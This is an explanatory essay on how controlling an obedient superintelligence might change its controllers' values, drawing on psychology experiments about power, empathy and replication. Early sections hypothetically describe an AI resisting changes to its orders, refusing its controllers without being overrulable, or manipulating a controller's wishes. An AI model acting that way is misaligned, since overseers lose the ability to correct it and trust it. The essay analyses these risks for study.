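# How possessing aligned superintelligence might change the values of those who control it

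## What the question is and what would count as evidence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. Much of the worry about it concerns systems that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. A different problem arises if engineers succeed in building a system that faithfully does what some person or small group wants. The people whose instructions it follows, its controllers, would then hold more power than anyone before them. Power here means control over what happens to other people, with discretion over how to use it. The future would depend on what the controllers wanted and on whether years of holding such power changed what they wanted. Whether power changes people in this way is mainly a question about people, and psychologists, economists and historians have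 long studied smaller versions of it.

### Obedient AI and AI with values of its own

People use "alignment" for two aims. The narrower aim is an intent-aligned AI, one that is "trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is its operator. Paul Christiano (2018) gave this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* and compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or make a moral mistake, and the definition requires it to correct moral mistakes only to the extent that the employer wants them corrected. H need not be the public. According to a comment under the post *intent alignment seems incoherent*, the term usually means doing what "some person or limited group" wants. A value-aligned AI, by contrast, acts on good values of its own and can refuse what its controllers ask.

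Developers currently train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, as Seth Herd notes in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). Herd, who writes on alignment strategy, expects obedience to be the main target for the first truly dangerous systems. One reason, which Herd gave in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), is that obedience spares developers the hard work of specifying human values precisely and in a form that stays stable. Another is that the people choosing the target would like to stay in control.

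An intent-aligned system's target is, in Herd's words, "what this specific human says they want right now". An AI that cares only about completing its last order has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that order, because a changed order never gets completed. Herd proposes ranking future commands above the present one, which lets controllers correct their mistakes but also means the system always follows the latest command. Suppose a controller orders the system in year one to hold free elections everywhere in year ten, then gets used to ruling and cancels the order in year eight. An intent-aligned system drops the elections. A value-aligned system might refuse to cancel them, but if its values were bad, nobody could overrule it. Herd predicts in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that long-run outcomes would depend less on the values a ruler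 starts with than on those the ruler reaches after decades or centuries.

Could the system simply hold its controllers to their first wishes? *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out the choice formally. It represents a person's preferences as a function that scores outcomes, lets the function change over time, and asks which version should do the scoring. Applied to the elections, the options come apart:

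- If the year-one function scores everything, the system holds the elections against the controller's current orders.
- If each year's function scores that year, the system cancels them.
- If the final function scores everything, the system has a reason to steer the controller towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

Freezing controllers' first wishes can also go wrong, because a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who would choose differently with better information from people whose values have really changed. An AI could serve the first group by working out the better-informed choice, but that method gives no answer for the second. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that only some changes in moral preference deserve to count, and that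 identifying them requires knowing what caused the change. The suspected cause here is the power that comes with controlling a superintelligence.

### Acton's letter

The best-known claim about that cause is the English Catholic historian Lord Acton's sentence "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He wrote it from Cannes on 5 April 1887, in the letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, answering a frank reply from Mandell Creighton to a hostile book review. Acton had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's *History of the Papacy* for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. The appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* records that Acton's covering letter called the review "the work of an enemy".

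Acton was writing about how historians should judge the dead. He wrote that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and that Creighton had called the later medieval papacy tolerant and enlightened. Acton refused to judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". He thought any presumption should be against the powerful and grow with their power, because historians have to make up for "the want of legal responsibility". His famous sentence about power corrupting comes directly after this argument.

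So Acton was laying down a rule for judges, and he supported it with a handful of rulers picked for their crimes. He cites Elizabeth I, who reportedly asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III, who ordered a minister to wipe out a clan. He does not compare them with similar people who never ruled. His next sentence points to a different theory. "Great men are almost always bad men", he wrote, including those who have influence without authority, and authority cannot have corrupted a man who never had any. Creighton's reply of 9 April added other causes. He described the powerful as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power", and constrained by the institutions they represented. He thought they often did not know what they were doing.

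Herbert Butterfield (1931) pointed out in *The Whig Interpretation of History* that Acton's thesis could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one. If the office corrupted the ruler, some of the blame shifts from him to the office. Whether it should shift this way depends on which of several different things happened to him.

### One official, five explanations

Dorn, an invented official, spends ten years as a clerk in a city's building department without a complaint against him. The mayor then makes him head of permits. Two years later he is taking money from developers and approving their plans without reading them. The publicly known facts are the same in each of the cases below.

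In one version, the office has changed what Dorn wants. As a clerk, he would have refused a cash bribe even when no one was watching. Two years of deference and expensive lunches have given him a taste for both, which he would keep if he lost the job. This is value change, a lasting change in what a person wants for its own sake. Better hiring would not have helped, because he didn't have these desires when the mayor hired him. Surveillance would reduce the bribes without changing what he wants. The city would do better to keep terms short, so that people leave the office before their values change much.

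Perhaps, though, Dorn always wanted the money. When he was a clerk, he shared a room with a supervisor who read his files, and now nobody reads them. This would be disinhibition, which means acting on wishes one already had because fear or social pressure no longer holds one back. Short terms in office do little to prevent it, since Dorn may take his first bribe in his first week. He needs to be accountable to someone who can see what he did and punish him for it.

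Selection could explain Dorn's corruption even if power did not change him. On this explanation, six clerks could have applied to be head of permits, but five found the job dull, and Dorn campaigned for it because he had heard how much developers pay in bribes. Heads of permits will then be more corrupt than clerks in every city that fills the job this way, even if the job barely changes them. The remedy is to change the appointment process, by vetting candidates or drawing lots among those who are qualified.

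Or Dorn's incentives may have changed while his character stayed the same. The mayor's party demands a monthly payment from every head of department, sets it higher than an honest salary can cover, and dismisses those who fall behind. A more honest replacement would face the same demand, so the city has to abolish the payment to fix the problem. The line between this explanation and disinhibition is blurry, because losing a supervisor also changes a person's incentives. The distinction still seems worth drawing, because losing a restraint only lets a person act on a wish they already had, while a new pressure can push someone without that wish to do the same thing.

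Finally, Dorn may not know that he is doing wrong. His deputies owe him their jobs. They tell him that the payments are a customary fee and that inspectors have checked the plans, and they don't mention the stairwell that collapsed in the spring. Sycophancy, an adviser's habit of flattering and agreeing with the person it serves, has left him with worse information than he had as a clerk. He needs a source of facts that does not depend on his favour.

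In real cases, power will both let people act on wishes they already had and change what they want. The balance between the two matters a good deal to anyone deciding whom to trust with an intent-aligned superintelligence. Vetting could in principle catch a candidate who already has bad wishes, but not one who sincerely promises elections in year ten and stops wanting them in year eight.

### What a good test needs

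To tell the explanations apart, researchers could hold a lottery for the post of head of permits among several hundred willing clerks in many cities. This would remove selection, because winners and losers would be alike on average at the start. The researchers would measure how each clerk handles money when the clerk believes nobody is watching, once before the draw, again during the term and again after it ended. If a clerk showed a wish to steal in the first test but acted on it only in office, that would suggest disinhibition. A wish that appeared during the term and persisted after the clerk returned to an ordinary desk would suggest value change. The researchers would also have to keep salaries, party demands and access to facts the same for everyone, or vary them separately.

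The stakes need to be real, since people are kinder on questionnaires than with cash, and the test has to run long enough for a lasting change to occur. Nobody has run this experiment. Laboratory studies can assign power at random, but usually over something small and for about an hour. Historical rulers had armies and decades in office, but they weren't chosen at random. Some events fall between these two because they assign real power almost at random, such as elections decided by a few votes.

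Numbers matter too, and a few statistical terms recur wherever researchers argue about power. An effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individuals differ:

*d* = (average of the powerful group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

If heads of permits average 54 on some scale of dishonesty, clerks average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Even when the effect is large, the two groups overlap a lot. If scores follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.8, a randomly chosen head would be more dishonest than a randomly chosen clerk about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if power had no effect.

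Any such figure is an estimate based on the people who took part. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. With 25 people in each group, a measured *d* of 0.4 has an interval from about −0.2 to 1.0, so power could make people slightly more honest or much less honest. With 400 in each group, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.26 to 0.54. Researchers need about 390 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2.

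Small studies are more misleading when journals prefer positive results, which is called publication bias. If the true effect is a *d* of 0.2, and many teams test it with 25 people per group, journals might print only the studies whose confidence interval lies wholly above zero. A study that small meets this standard only if it finds a *d* of about 0.57 or more. Every printed result will then be at least nearly three times the true effect, and a reader who averages them will be confident in an estimate that is far too high. The best protection is direct replication, which means repeating a study with the same method on new people, and publishing the result either way. A successful replication shows that the original result was not a fluke, but not whether scores on a laboratory task have much to do with how people use real power over others.

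### How control of a superintelligence would differ

Dorn has a pension and answers to a boss and a city council, so even a perfect study of him might not show how controlling an intent-aligned superintelligence would change someone's values. That control would differ from his position, and from every kind of power yet studied, in five ways.

1. Scale. The controllers' choices would reach everyone alive and perhaps everyone born later. Emperors governed only part of the world, and the typical experimental subject governs two or three strangers.
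2. Duration. Herd's scenarios run for decades or centuries, which presumes medicine that greatly extends life. The longest reigns in history ended within a lifetime.
3. Security. Secure power is power that its holder has no realistic fear of losing. No ruler has had it: as Herd observes, none could prevent their own death, and many monarchs faced torture for themselves and their families if they lost their grip.
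4. No need for human helpers. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could desert, leak or go slow. If machines do all that work, a refusal by humans stops nothing.
5. An adviser that always obeys. A minister flatters to keep the job, and may resign in disgust. An intent-aligned AI has no career to protect and would not resign. It would give hard truths to a controller who wanted them and praise to one who wanted praise.

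These features could change a ruler's values in different directions. Security removes the fear that drove many rulers to kill their rivals, but it also removes accountability. An obedient adviser could correct a ruler's ignorance or let the ruler remain comfortably ignorant forever. Herd's argument that secure power would improve most people could therefore be right. It resembles the idea that "the office sanctifies the holder of it", which Acton called the worst of heresies. These opposing effects also mean that we can't predict what great power does to people by scaling up the effects of a little power. A student's good behavior for an hour is weak evidence of how a ruler would behave after forty years in power, and a tyrant who murdered out of fear is an uncertain guide to how a ruler with nothing to fear would behave.

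## Students put in charge of others: Kipnis's managers and the Stanford prison

Two early experiments on power, from 1971 and 1972, briefly gave students authority over other people. In both, the experimenters decided who would have power, so what the powerful did cannot be explained by the kind of people who seek or win it.

### Managers with and without powers

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company. The workers did not exist. Half the managers could give raises, dock pay or transfer workers, and the other half could only try to persuade them. Afterwards the managers rated their workers and said whether they would like to meet them for a coffee or a Coke.

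MacLellan (2013) reports in an undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, that the managers with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them, or 16 per cent. The managers without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no choice, so this comparison shows only that people use the means of influence they have.

Managers scored each worker's ability and value to the company, and said whether they would rehire or promote the worker. Those with powers gave significantly lower scores, and the more often they had tried to influence their workers, the less they valued them. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' efforts to the workers' own motivation, while those with powers more often credited something external, such as pay. Only 35 per cent of managers with powers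 wanted to meet the worker, compared with 79 per cent of those without. Kipnis had invented the workers, so differences in how hard they worked can't explain these results.

Each group had only 14 people, though. The percentages for the coffee question correspond to about 5 of 14 managers in one group and 11 of 14 in the other. If power made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twenty. The 198 attempts don't make the sample bigger, because the same 14 people made all of them. Business students may also be readier to command others than most people are. MacLellan cites a 1973 study in which they scored higher than working managers on a test of willingness to manipulate others. And Kipnis's managers had little to gain by thinking badly of their workers, unlike the leaders who divided real money in the later Lausanne experiments.

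### How control could lead to contempt

Kipnis went on to develop a theory that he called "the metamorphic effects of power". Festa (1991), in *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes*, sets it out as a sequence:

1. A person with power uses strong means, such as orders or threats, and the other person complies.
2. The powerful person concludes that this control produced the work, and not the other person's ability or motivation.
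3. The powerful person then thinks less of the other, because people tend to look down on anyone who seems not to control their own behaviour.
4. The powerful person keeps a distance and uses more control the next time.

Suppose a manager threatens to dock a diligent worker's pay, and she works hard, as she would have done anyway. The manager can't see what she would have done without the threat, so he can reasonably be unsure why she worked hard. His mistake is to assume that the threat made her do it. Once he assumes that, he has no reason to think she is diligent or to stop threatening her, so he never finds out that he was wrong.

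The sequence starts with a false belief and could end in value change. It resembles the version of Dorn's story in which flattering deputies leave him misinformed, except that here nobody has to lie. Kipnis argued in 1987 that people who have come to see others this way may refuse to share power even if they dislike the idea of ruling, because they "genuinely believe" that the others cannot take part in democracy. A controller who cancelled the elections promised for year ten could sincerely believe the same. If machines did nearly all useful work by then, the controller would be right at the second step that other people's efforts produced very little, though we can only guess whether contempt would follow.

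### Later tests of the sequence

MacLellan found no modern replication of the 1972 experiment, and at least nine specialists he asked knew of none. So he ran a small pilot study, adapted for email. He wrote to all students on business and international development programmes at two universities, offered a ten-dollar gift card, and got seven participants. Each sat alone at a computer and supervised two students who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in the next room. Four of the seven could raise a worker's pay by two dollars, threaten to cut it by two dollars, or fire the worker.

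Only two of the 28 messages threatened punishment, one from each group. MacLellan contrasted this with the 84 per cent of attempts in which Kipnis's managers had used their powers, and suggested that blunt uses of power had become less acceptable. The contrast is misleading because MacLellan counted only punishments as uses of power, whereas Kipnis also counted raises, which all four of MacLellan's managers with powers offered. MacLellan found no significant difference in how the two groups rated their workers, but seven people are too few to reveal anything except an enormous effect, and three of them openly doubted that the workers existed. The pilot therefore neither confirms Kipnis's result nor counts against it.

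Festa's own experiment was much larger and used real subordinates. He told each of 131 leaders to behave either autocratically or democratically while leading two people through a problem-solving task. He then gave each group a made-up score that was low, average or high. Contrary to what Kipnis would have predicted, the autocratic leaders did not think significantly less of their subordinates, or significantly more of themselves, than the democratic leaders did. The score mattered more. Leaders who heard that their group had done well thought better of everyone in it, including themselves.

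This counts against the sequence, but not decisively. With about 65 leaders using each style, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. The leaders also knew the experimenter had chosen their style, so they may not have felt the control was their own.

Kipnis and his colleagues had found supporting evidence outside the laboratory in a 1976 study of dating and married couples, where people who used strong tactics on their partners also thought less of them. But as Festa points out, people may simply bully partners they already look down on. *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of earlier studies, provides broader support. It found that as power rose, people rated others lower and themselves higher, although the size of the effect depended heavily on each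 study's methods. This makes the lower ratings more believable, but it doesn't show that Kipnis explained them correctly, since a boss might also mark people down to protect his own position.

*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports on a far larger meta-analysis, led by Tyler Sabey and covering more than 400 studies, which found that power works mainly through emotion and amplifies the traits leaders already have. A 2001 experiment described by MacLellan fits this account. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh let students divide work between themselves and absent partners. Students who treated relationships as exchanges gave more work to the partner, while those who felt responsible for others took on more themselves. Amplifying people's traits is closer to removing their inhibitions than to changing their values. If that is the main effect of power, vetting the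 future controllers of superintelligence would help a good deal.

### The Stanford prison

The Stanford prison experiment seemed to show that vetting would be nearly useless. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned 24 young male volunteers to be guards or prisoners. By the second day, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the guards were tormenting the prisoners psychologically. Guards stripped, hooded and chained prisoners and deprived them of food and sleep. Half of the prisoners had breakdowns, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week experiment after six days.

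Zimbardo and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the guards' aggression was a "'natural' consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'". On this view, the role causes the behavior, and almost anyone in it would act the same way. But Zimbardo himself noted that some guards exploited their power, some were tough but fair, and others sided with the prisoners.

The guards also had guidance from Zimbardo, so they were not simply following their impulses. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) quotes the briefing he gave them beforehand. He told them that they could make the prisoners bored and afraid, and could make them feel that the guards and experimenters controlled their lives completely. He also said, "We're going to take away their individuality in various ways."

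The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archive for a book, *Histoire d'un mensonge* ("Story of a Lie"), and an article in *American Psychologist* (2019). Le Texier reported that the guards had received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners and knew what results the experimenters wanted. Nobody had told the guards that they were subjects too, so they could see themselves as the experimenters' assistants.

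In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes an 18-minute tape as perhaps the most revealing item in the archive. On it, David Jaffe, who played the warden, presses a reluctant guard named John Mark to be tougher and tells him that the findings will help the cause of prison reform. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague argue in Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* that the role alone did not make the guards cruel, and that guards hurt prisoners when they identified with the experimenters and adopted their aims. The tape is good evidence that Jaffe appealed to a cause, but weaker evidence that the appeal moved the guards who were cruel, since Mark was not one of them.

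The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* covers the dispute that followed, in which Zimbardo faced accusations of fraud and some participants said they had only been acting. Zimbardo replied in 2018 that he had forbidden the guards to hit anyone and that nobody had given them detailed instructions on how to be guards. He maintained that the experiment still showed how strongly a situation can shape behaviour. He had a point, because a general order to make people feel powerless leaves the particular humiliations to whoever carries it out, and prisoners woken at night lose sleep even if the guard is acting. But once an experimenter has asked guards to frighten prisoners, their doing so can't support the original claim that such behaviour results naturally from wearing the uniform.

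### The same roles with other instructions

In 1979, Lovibond and colleagues tested the effect of the briefing by changing it while keeping the roles of guard and prisoner. They trained guards to respect prisoners as individuals and include them in decisions. Reicher and Haslam report that both sides then behaved far less aggressively than at Stanford.

Reicher and Haslam ran a mock prison in December 2001, which the BBC filmed. They chose 15 well-adjusted men from 332 applicants, sorted them into groups of three with similar scores on racism, authoritarianism and social dominance, and drew one guard at random from each group. The five guards had keys, a surveillance post, an isolation cell and much better food than the prisoners, whom they could put on bread and water. The experimenters asked the guards to keep the prison running smoothly and banned violence, but otherwise let them act as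 they pleased.

Several of the five guards felt uneasy about using their authority, and the group never agreed on how to run the prison. Reicher and Haslam had predicted instead that the guards would identify with their position from the start and impose their power. Many of the prisoners behaved well at first, because the experimenters had told them that a prisoner who showed the right qualities might be promoted to guard. One was promoted on the third day. The experimenters then ruled out further promotions, so the remaining prisoners had nothing left to compete for and began to work together. One threw his lunch plate to the floor and demanded better food, while the guards argued about whether to punish him or give way. On the sixth evening, prisoners broke out of a cell and occupied the guards' quarters, and everyone accepted that the guards' rule was over.

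Most of the men then agreed to live as a self-governing commune. It worked well for a short time, but it had no way of dealing with members who broke its rules, and within a day some of them were plotting against it. Four men, three of them former prisoners, proposed a new and harsher prison with themselves as guards. The commune's supporters had lost heart and put up little resistance. The experimenters ended the study on its eighth day, before the four could try their plan. Reicher and Haslam concluded that people come to accept tyranny when their groups fail and they feel powerless.

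The men in charge of the first regime were reluctant and had been assigned at random, whereas the would-be guards of the second had volunteered. The three former prisoners among them had never been guards, so neither the role nor any experience of power explains why they wanted to rule. Outside a laboratory, people usually get power by seeking it, so the second group may be the better guide to who ends up controlling an AI.

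Together, the prison studies are good evidence that a powerful role alone is not enough to make people cruel. They are less clear about what else is needed. The briefing probably caused much of the cruelty at Stanford, since guards with a gentler briefing behaved better in 1979, though these were different people in a different place. The evidence that identifying with a cause matters comes mostly from the Stanford tapes and from the BBC guards, who did not identify with their role and hardly used its powers. But the BBC guards also knew that a television audience would see what they did, which is a strong form of accountability, and the experimenters had screened out hostile applicants. Either of these could also explain their restraint.

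People who controlled a superintelligence would have no experimenter above them asking them to treat others more harshly. But they might well have a cause, and they could tell themselves what Jaffe told Mark, that harsh treatment now would do good later. The BBC guards lost power because they could not agree among themselves and the prisoners stopped cooperating. Neither problem would stop a single controller who needed no human helpers.

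## The letter E on the forehead: does feeling powerful reduce empathy?

Kipnis's managers and Zimbardo's guards had someone to command, or thought they did. In many later experiments, psychologists have asked participants to remember having power instead of giving them any. Adam Galinsky and colleagues introduced this recall method in 2003. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone. The other half usually write about a time when someone had power over them.

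The method is cheap, and it assigns participants at random, so the kind of people who gain power can't explain a difference in empathy. The method also removes nearly everything about power except the feeling, since nobody gains money, subordinates or rivals. If empathy still falls, feeling powerful may be enough to reduce it.

Galinsky and three colleagues reported such a fall in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In their best-known test, students who had written one of the two essays drew a capital E on their foreheads. An E that reads correctly from the drawer's side looks backwards to anyone facing them. Of the students who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew the E this way, compared with 12 per cent of those who had recalled someone else having power over them.

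Drawing the E so that an onlooker can read it takes perspective-taking, which means working out what another person sees, knows or feels. Empathy usually also includes sharing the feeling or caring about it. A person can be excellent at perspective-taking without caring, as a good con man is. A ruler who lost only the skill of perspective-taking would be misinformed about other people, much like Dorn with his flattering deputies, but might still wish them well. A lasting loss of concern would be a change in values, and we would worry about that more than about the loss of skill in someone who controlled a superintelligence.

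### Repeating the test on three thousand people

The 2006 paper also included a test that is easier to run on a computer. Students read about having a bad meal with a colleague at a restaurant the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emails the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, and a low rating meant they had failed to set aside their own knowledge.

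*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated this test with students at 20 North American institutions and with an online sample. Galinsky and another of the original researchers advised on the design.

| | Galinsky and colleagues, 2006 | Ebersole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 2,969 |
| Average rating after recalling power | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Average rating after recalling powerlessness | 4.84 | 3.80 |
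| *d* | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.12 to 1.41 | −0.04 to 0.10 |

A *d* of 0.03 means that a randomly chosen person from the powerless group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the powerful group about 51 per cent of the time. Only about one sample in twenty showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, which chance could easily produce. The powerful groups' averages are almost identical in the two studies, and the gap in 2006 came from an unusually high average in the powerless group. But the two studies drew on different students, so this comparison is weak evidence.

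The arithmetic of sample size explains how a *d* of 0.77 could shrink so far. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of size *d* at the usual threshold, an experiment needs this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance and the 0.84 sets the 80 per cent chance. For a *d* of 0.77, the formula gives about 26 people per group. For a *d* of 0.1, it gives 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570. The original study had about 21 people per group, so a true effect of 0.1 would have reached significance only about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if there were no effect. At that sample size, a result needed a *d* of at least 0.62 to reach significance. Many Labs 3 had nearly 1,500 people per group, which gave it about a 78 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. It would almost certainly have detected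 an effect of 0.2.

Many Labs 3 did not test the letter E. This is easy to miss because FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of a public atlas of replications, lists Many Labs 3 as the only replication of the 2006 paper and records the outcome as "failed", without saying which of the paper's experiments it repeated. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) ran the E test in person and then adapted it for American and British volunteers online.

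Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk reported an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of drawing the E so that it reads correctly to oneself. It equals 1 when power makes no difference. The percentages from 2006 give an odds ratio of about 3.6, whereas Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk found 0.85 overall, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33. Even if they had divided the odds the other way round, the interval would reach only 1.8, half the original figure. The online American sample leaned in the predicted direction and the others did not. They called the evidence mixed, which seems to overstate the support for the original finding.

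### What the essay does to its writer

Supporters of the recall method have an answer to these failures. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky, argued that the effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. This is reasonable, since a student who struggles to think of a time when she was in charge may finish the essay feeling less powerful than when she began.

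But the idea relies on an older claim that people draw conclusions from how easily examples come to mind, and that claim is also in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) concluded that the claim has no empirical support, citing among other evidence the only replication registered in advance. In Many Labs 3, people who wrote longer essays showed no larger effect, although length is only a rough sign of how easily a memory came. These findings don't refute the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, but their explanation needs its own large test before it can be used to defend the original result.

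It isn't certain that the essays make people feel powerful. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, 2015) used the method to retest a claim that recalling power improves golf putting. In the first experiment, raters who didn't know each student's instructions scored the essays for power on a scale from 1 to 8. Essays about power averaged 5.4 and essays about an ordinary encounter the day before averaged 1.3, so the students had followed the instructions. Yet when the students later rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the two groups hardly differed, at 3.5 and 3.3 on a five-point scale. A second experiment produced a clear difference in felt power, but no convincing difference in putting.

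The kind of power that people recall may also matter. Some psychologists distinguish social power, which is power over others, from personal power, which is freedom from others' control. Mayiwar and Lai tried to replicate an experiment comparing the two in 2019. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported them. They said that recalling the two kinds of power had again led to different amounts of stereotyping, and they blamed an unreliable measure for the weaker result. Someone in sole charge of an obedient superintelligence would have both kinds of power.

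### Compassion, motor resonance and violence

Other researchers have measured something closer to concern for others. Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) put a little over a hundred students in pairs of strangers and had them tell each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Those who felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion while they listened.

A face-to-face conversation about suffering is a much better test of compassion than drawing a letter on the forehead. But van Kleef and colleagues measured how powerful people already felt and did not assign the feeling at random. People who are less moved by others may come to feel powerful for that reason, which could explain the result.

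Jeremy Hogeveen and colleagues (2014) looked for an effect in the brain. When we watch someone move, the brain areas that would produce the same movement in us become slightly more active, an effect called motor resonance. A few dozen people wrote recall essays and then watched a video of a hand squeezing a ball, while the researchers used magnetic pulses to the scalp to measure how readily the motor cortex responded. People who had recalled power showed less resonance than people who had recalled powerlessness. This doesn't show that power reduces compassion, because motor resonance can occur without compassion, as it presumably does when a boxer watches an opponent's shoulders. Neither this result nor van Kleef's appears to have had a large direct replication.

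*The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (Guo and Yun, 2026), a Chinese study, found much bigger effects. In it, 146 students wrote recall essays and then rated statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". Those who had recalled power averaged 4.14 on a seven-point scale, and those who had recalled powerlessness averaged 5.33 (*d* = 1.45).

The students then took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words when violent ones share a key with pleasant or unpleasant ones. Both groups strongly associated violence with unpleasant things, but the association was weaker among those who had recalled power (*d* = 1.21). Lower empathy statistically accounted for about two-fifths of this difference. In a second experiment, with another 200 students, Guo and Yun replaced the essay with a word-search puzzle containing words such as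 "authority" and "command". Among those who saw the power words, students who were generally less empathetic showed a weaker aversion to violence.

The effect on empathy in the first experiment is too large to be explained by feelings of power alone. The essays raised students' feelings of power by a *d* of only 0.55, or about 0.6 after allowing for noise in the questionnaire. If the essays reduced empathy only by making students feel powerful, their effect on empathy, measured in standard deviations, should be no larger than their effect on feelings of power, but it was more than twice as large. Students who had just described being at someone's mercy may have been thinking hard about that person's moods, and so said they felt sensitive to emotions when asked on the next page. If so, the study provides little evidence about the effects of power.

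### Which group changed?

Guo and Yun had no neutral group, so their data fit two explanations equally well: recalling power lowers empathy, or recalling powerlessness raises it. If another 70 students had written about yesterday's lunch, an average of 5.3 on the empathy scale would have supported the first explanation, and an average of 4.1 the second. If the second is right, the controllers of a superintelligence would be no less empathetic than they are today, and everyone else would become more attentive to other people's feelings, perhaps anxiously so.

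This gap is common in research on power. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 257 compared only high power with low power. These are nicknamed "donut designs" because the middle is missing. Only 68 studies had a high, a low and a neutral group. A donut design cannot show whether high power, low power or both caused a difference. Yet among the donut studies whose discussions the reviewers could code, more than half attributed the difference to high power and only 6 per cent to low power.

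Neither the E test nor the restaurant test had a neutral group, but one other experiment in the 2006 paper did. In that experiment, people who had recalled having power made more mistakes in reading emotions from faces than the neutral group. This is better evidence for the original claim than the E test, though far fewer people have heard of it.

Leaving out the middle group can also hide an effect. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any relationship with unequal power encourages both people to think about what they can get out of each other. In their experiments, powerless people took less action than powerful people, but the two groups treated others as tools to the same extent. Researchers who compared only those two groups on this measure would have found no difference and might have concluded that power was harmless.

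Many Labs 3 has this weakness too, since both of its groups wrote about unequal relationships, which could have made both worse at perspective-taking. Its result still counts against the 2006 finding, because that finding was a difference between the same two conditions.

### Rewards, threats and 1,712 effects

Most of these researchers have worked from the approach-inhibition theory of power, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. The theory holds that powerful people behave differently because they face more rewards and fewer threats. A boss controls money and jobs, and few people can interfere with what he does, so he looks for opportunities, feels good, judges quickly and acts freely. His clerk depends on him and can suffer if he is displeased, so she watches for danger, feels anxious, thinks carefully and holds back. She also has more reason to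 study his face than he has to study hers.

This is mainly a theory of disinhibition. It doesn't cover whether thirty years of feeling free would change what the boss wants, and experiments in which students write for a few minutes can't test that.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, is the largest test of the theory so far. It combines 1,712 effects from 813 samples and 269,534 people. Sabey and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the theory well. Power is associated with more attention to rewards, quicker thinking, better moods and bolder behaviour, and these links are stronger than those between low power and caution.

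This analysis found a larger role for emotion than for thought. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, powerful people reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without power reported more fear, nervousness and distress. If mood matters more than thought, training powerful people to think more carefully about others may achieve less than one would hope.

A separate meta-analysis gives an idea of the sizes involved. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 245 samples and reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

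| Behaviour | Correlation with power |
|---|---|
| Useful boldness, such as speaking up or innovating | 0.21 |
| Harmful boldness, such as dishonesty or aggression | 0.19 |
| Passive restraint, such as silence or withdrawal | −0.24 |
| Considerate restraint, such as helping or altruism | −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Power was linked almost equally to useful and harmful boldness. Its link to less helping and altruism was the weakest of the four and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

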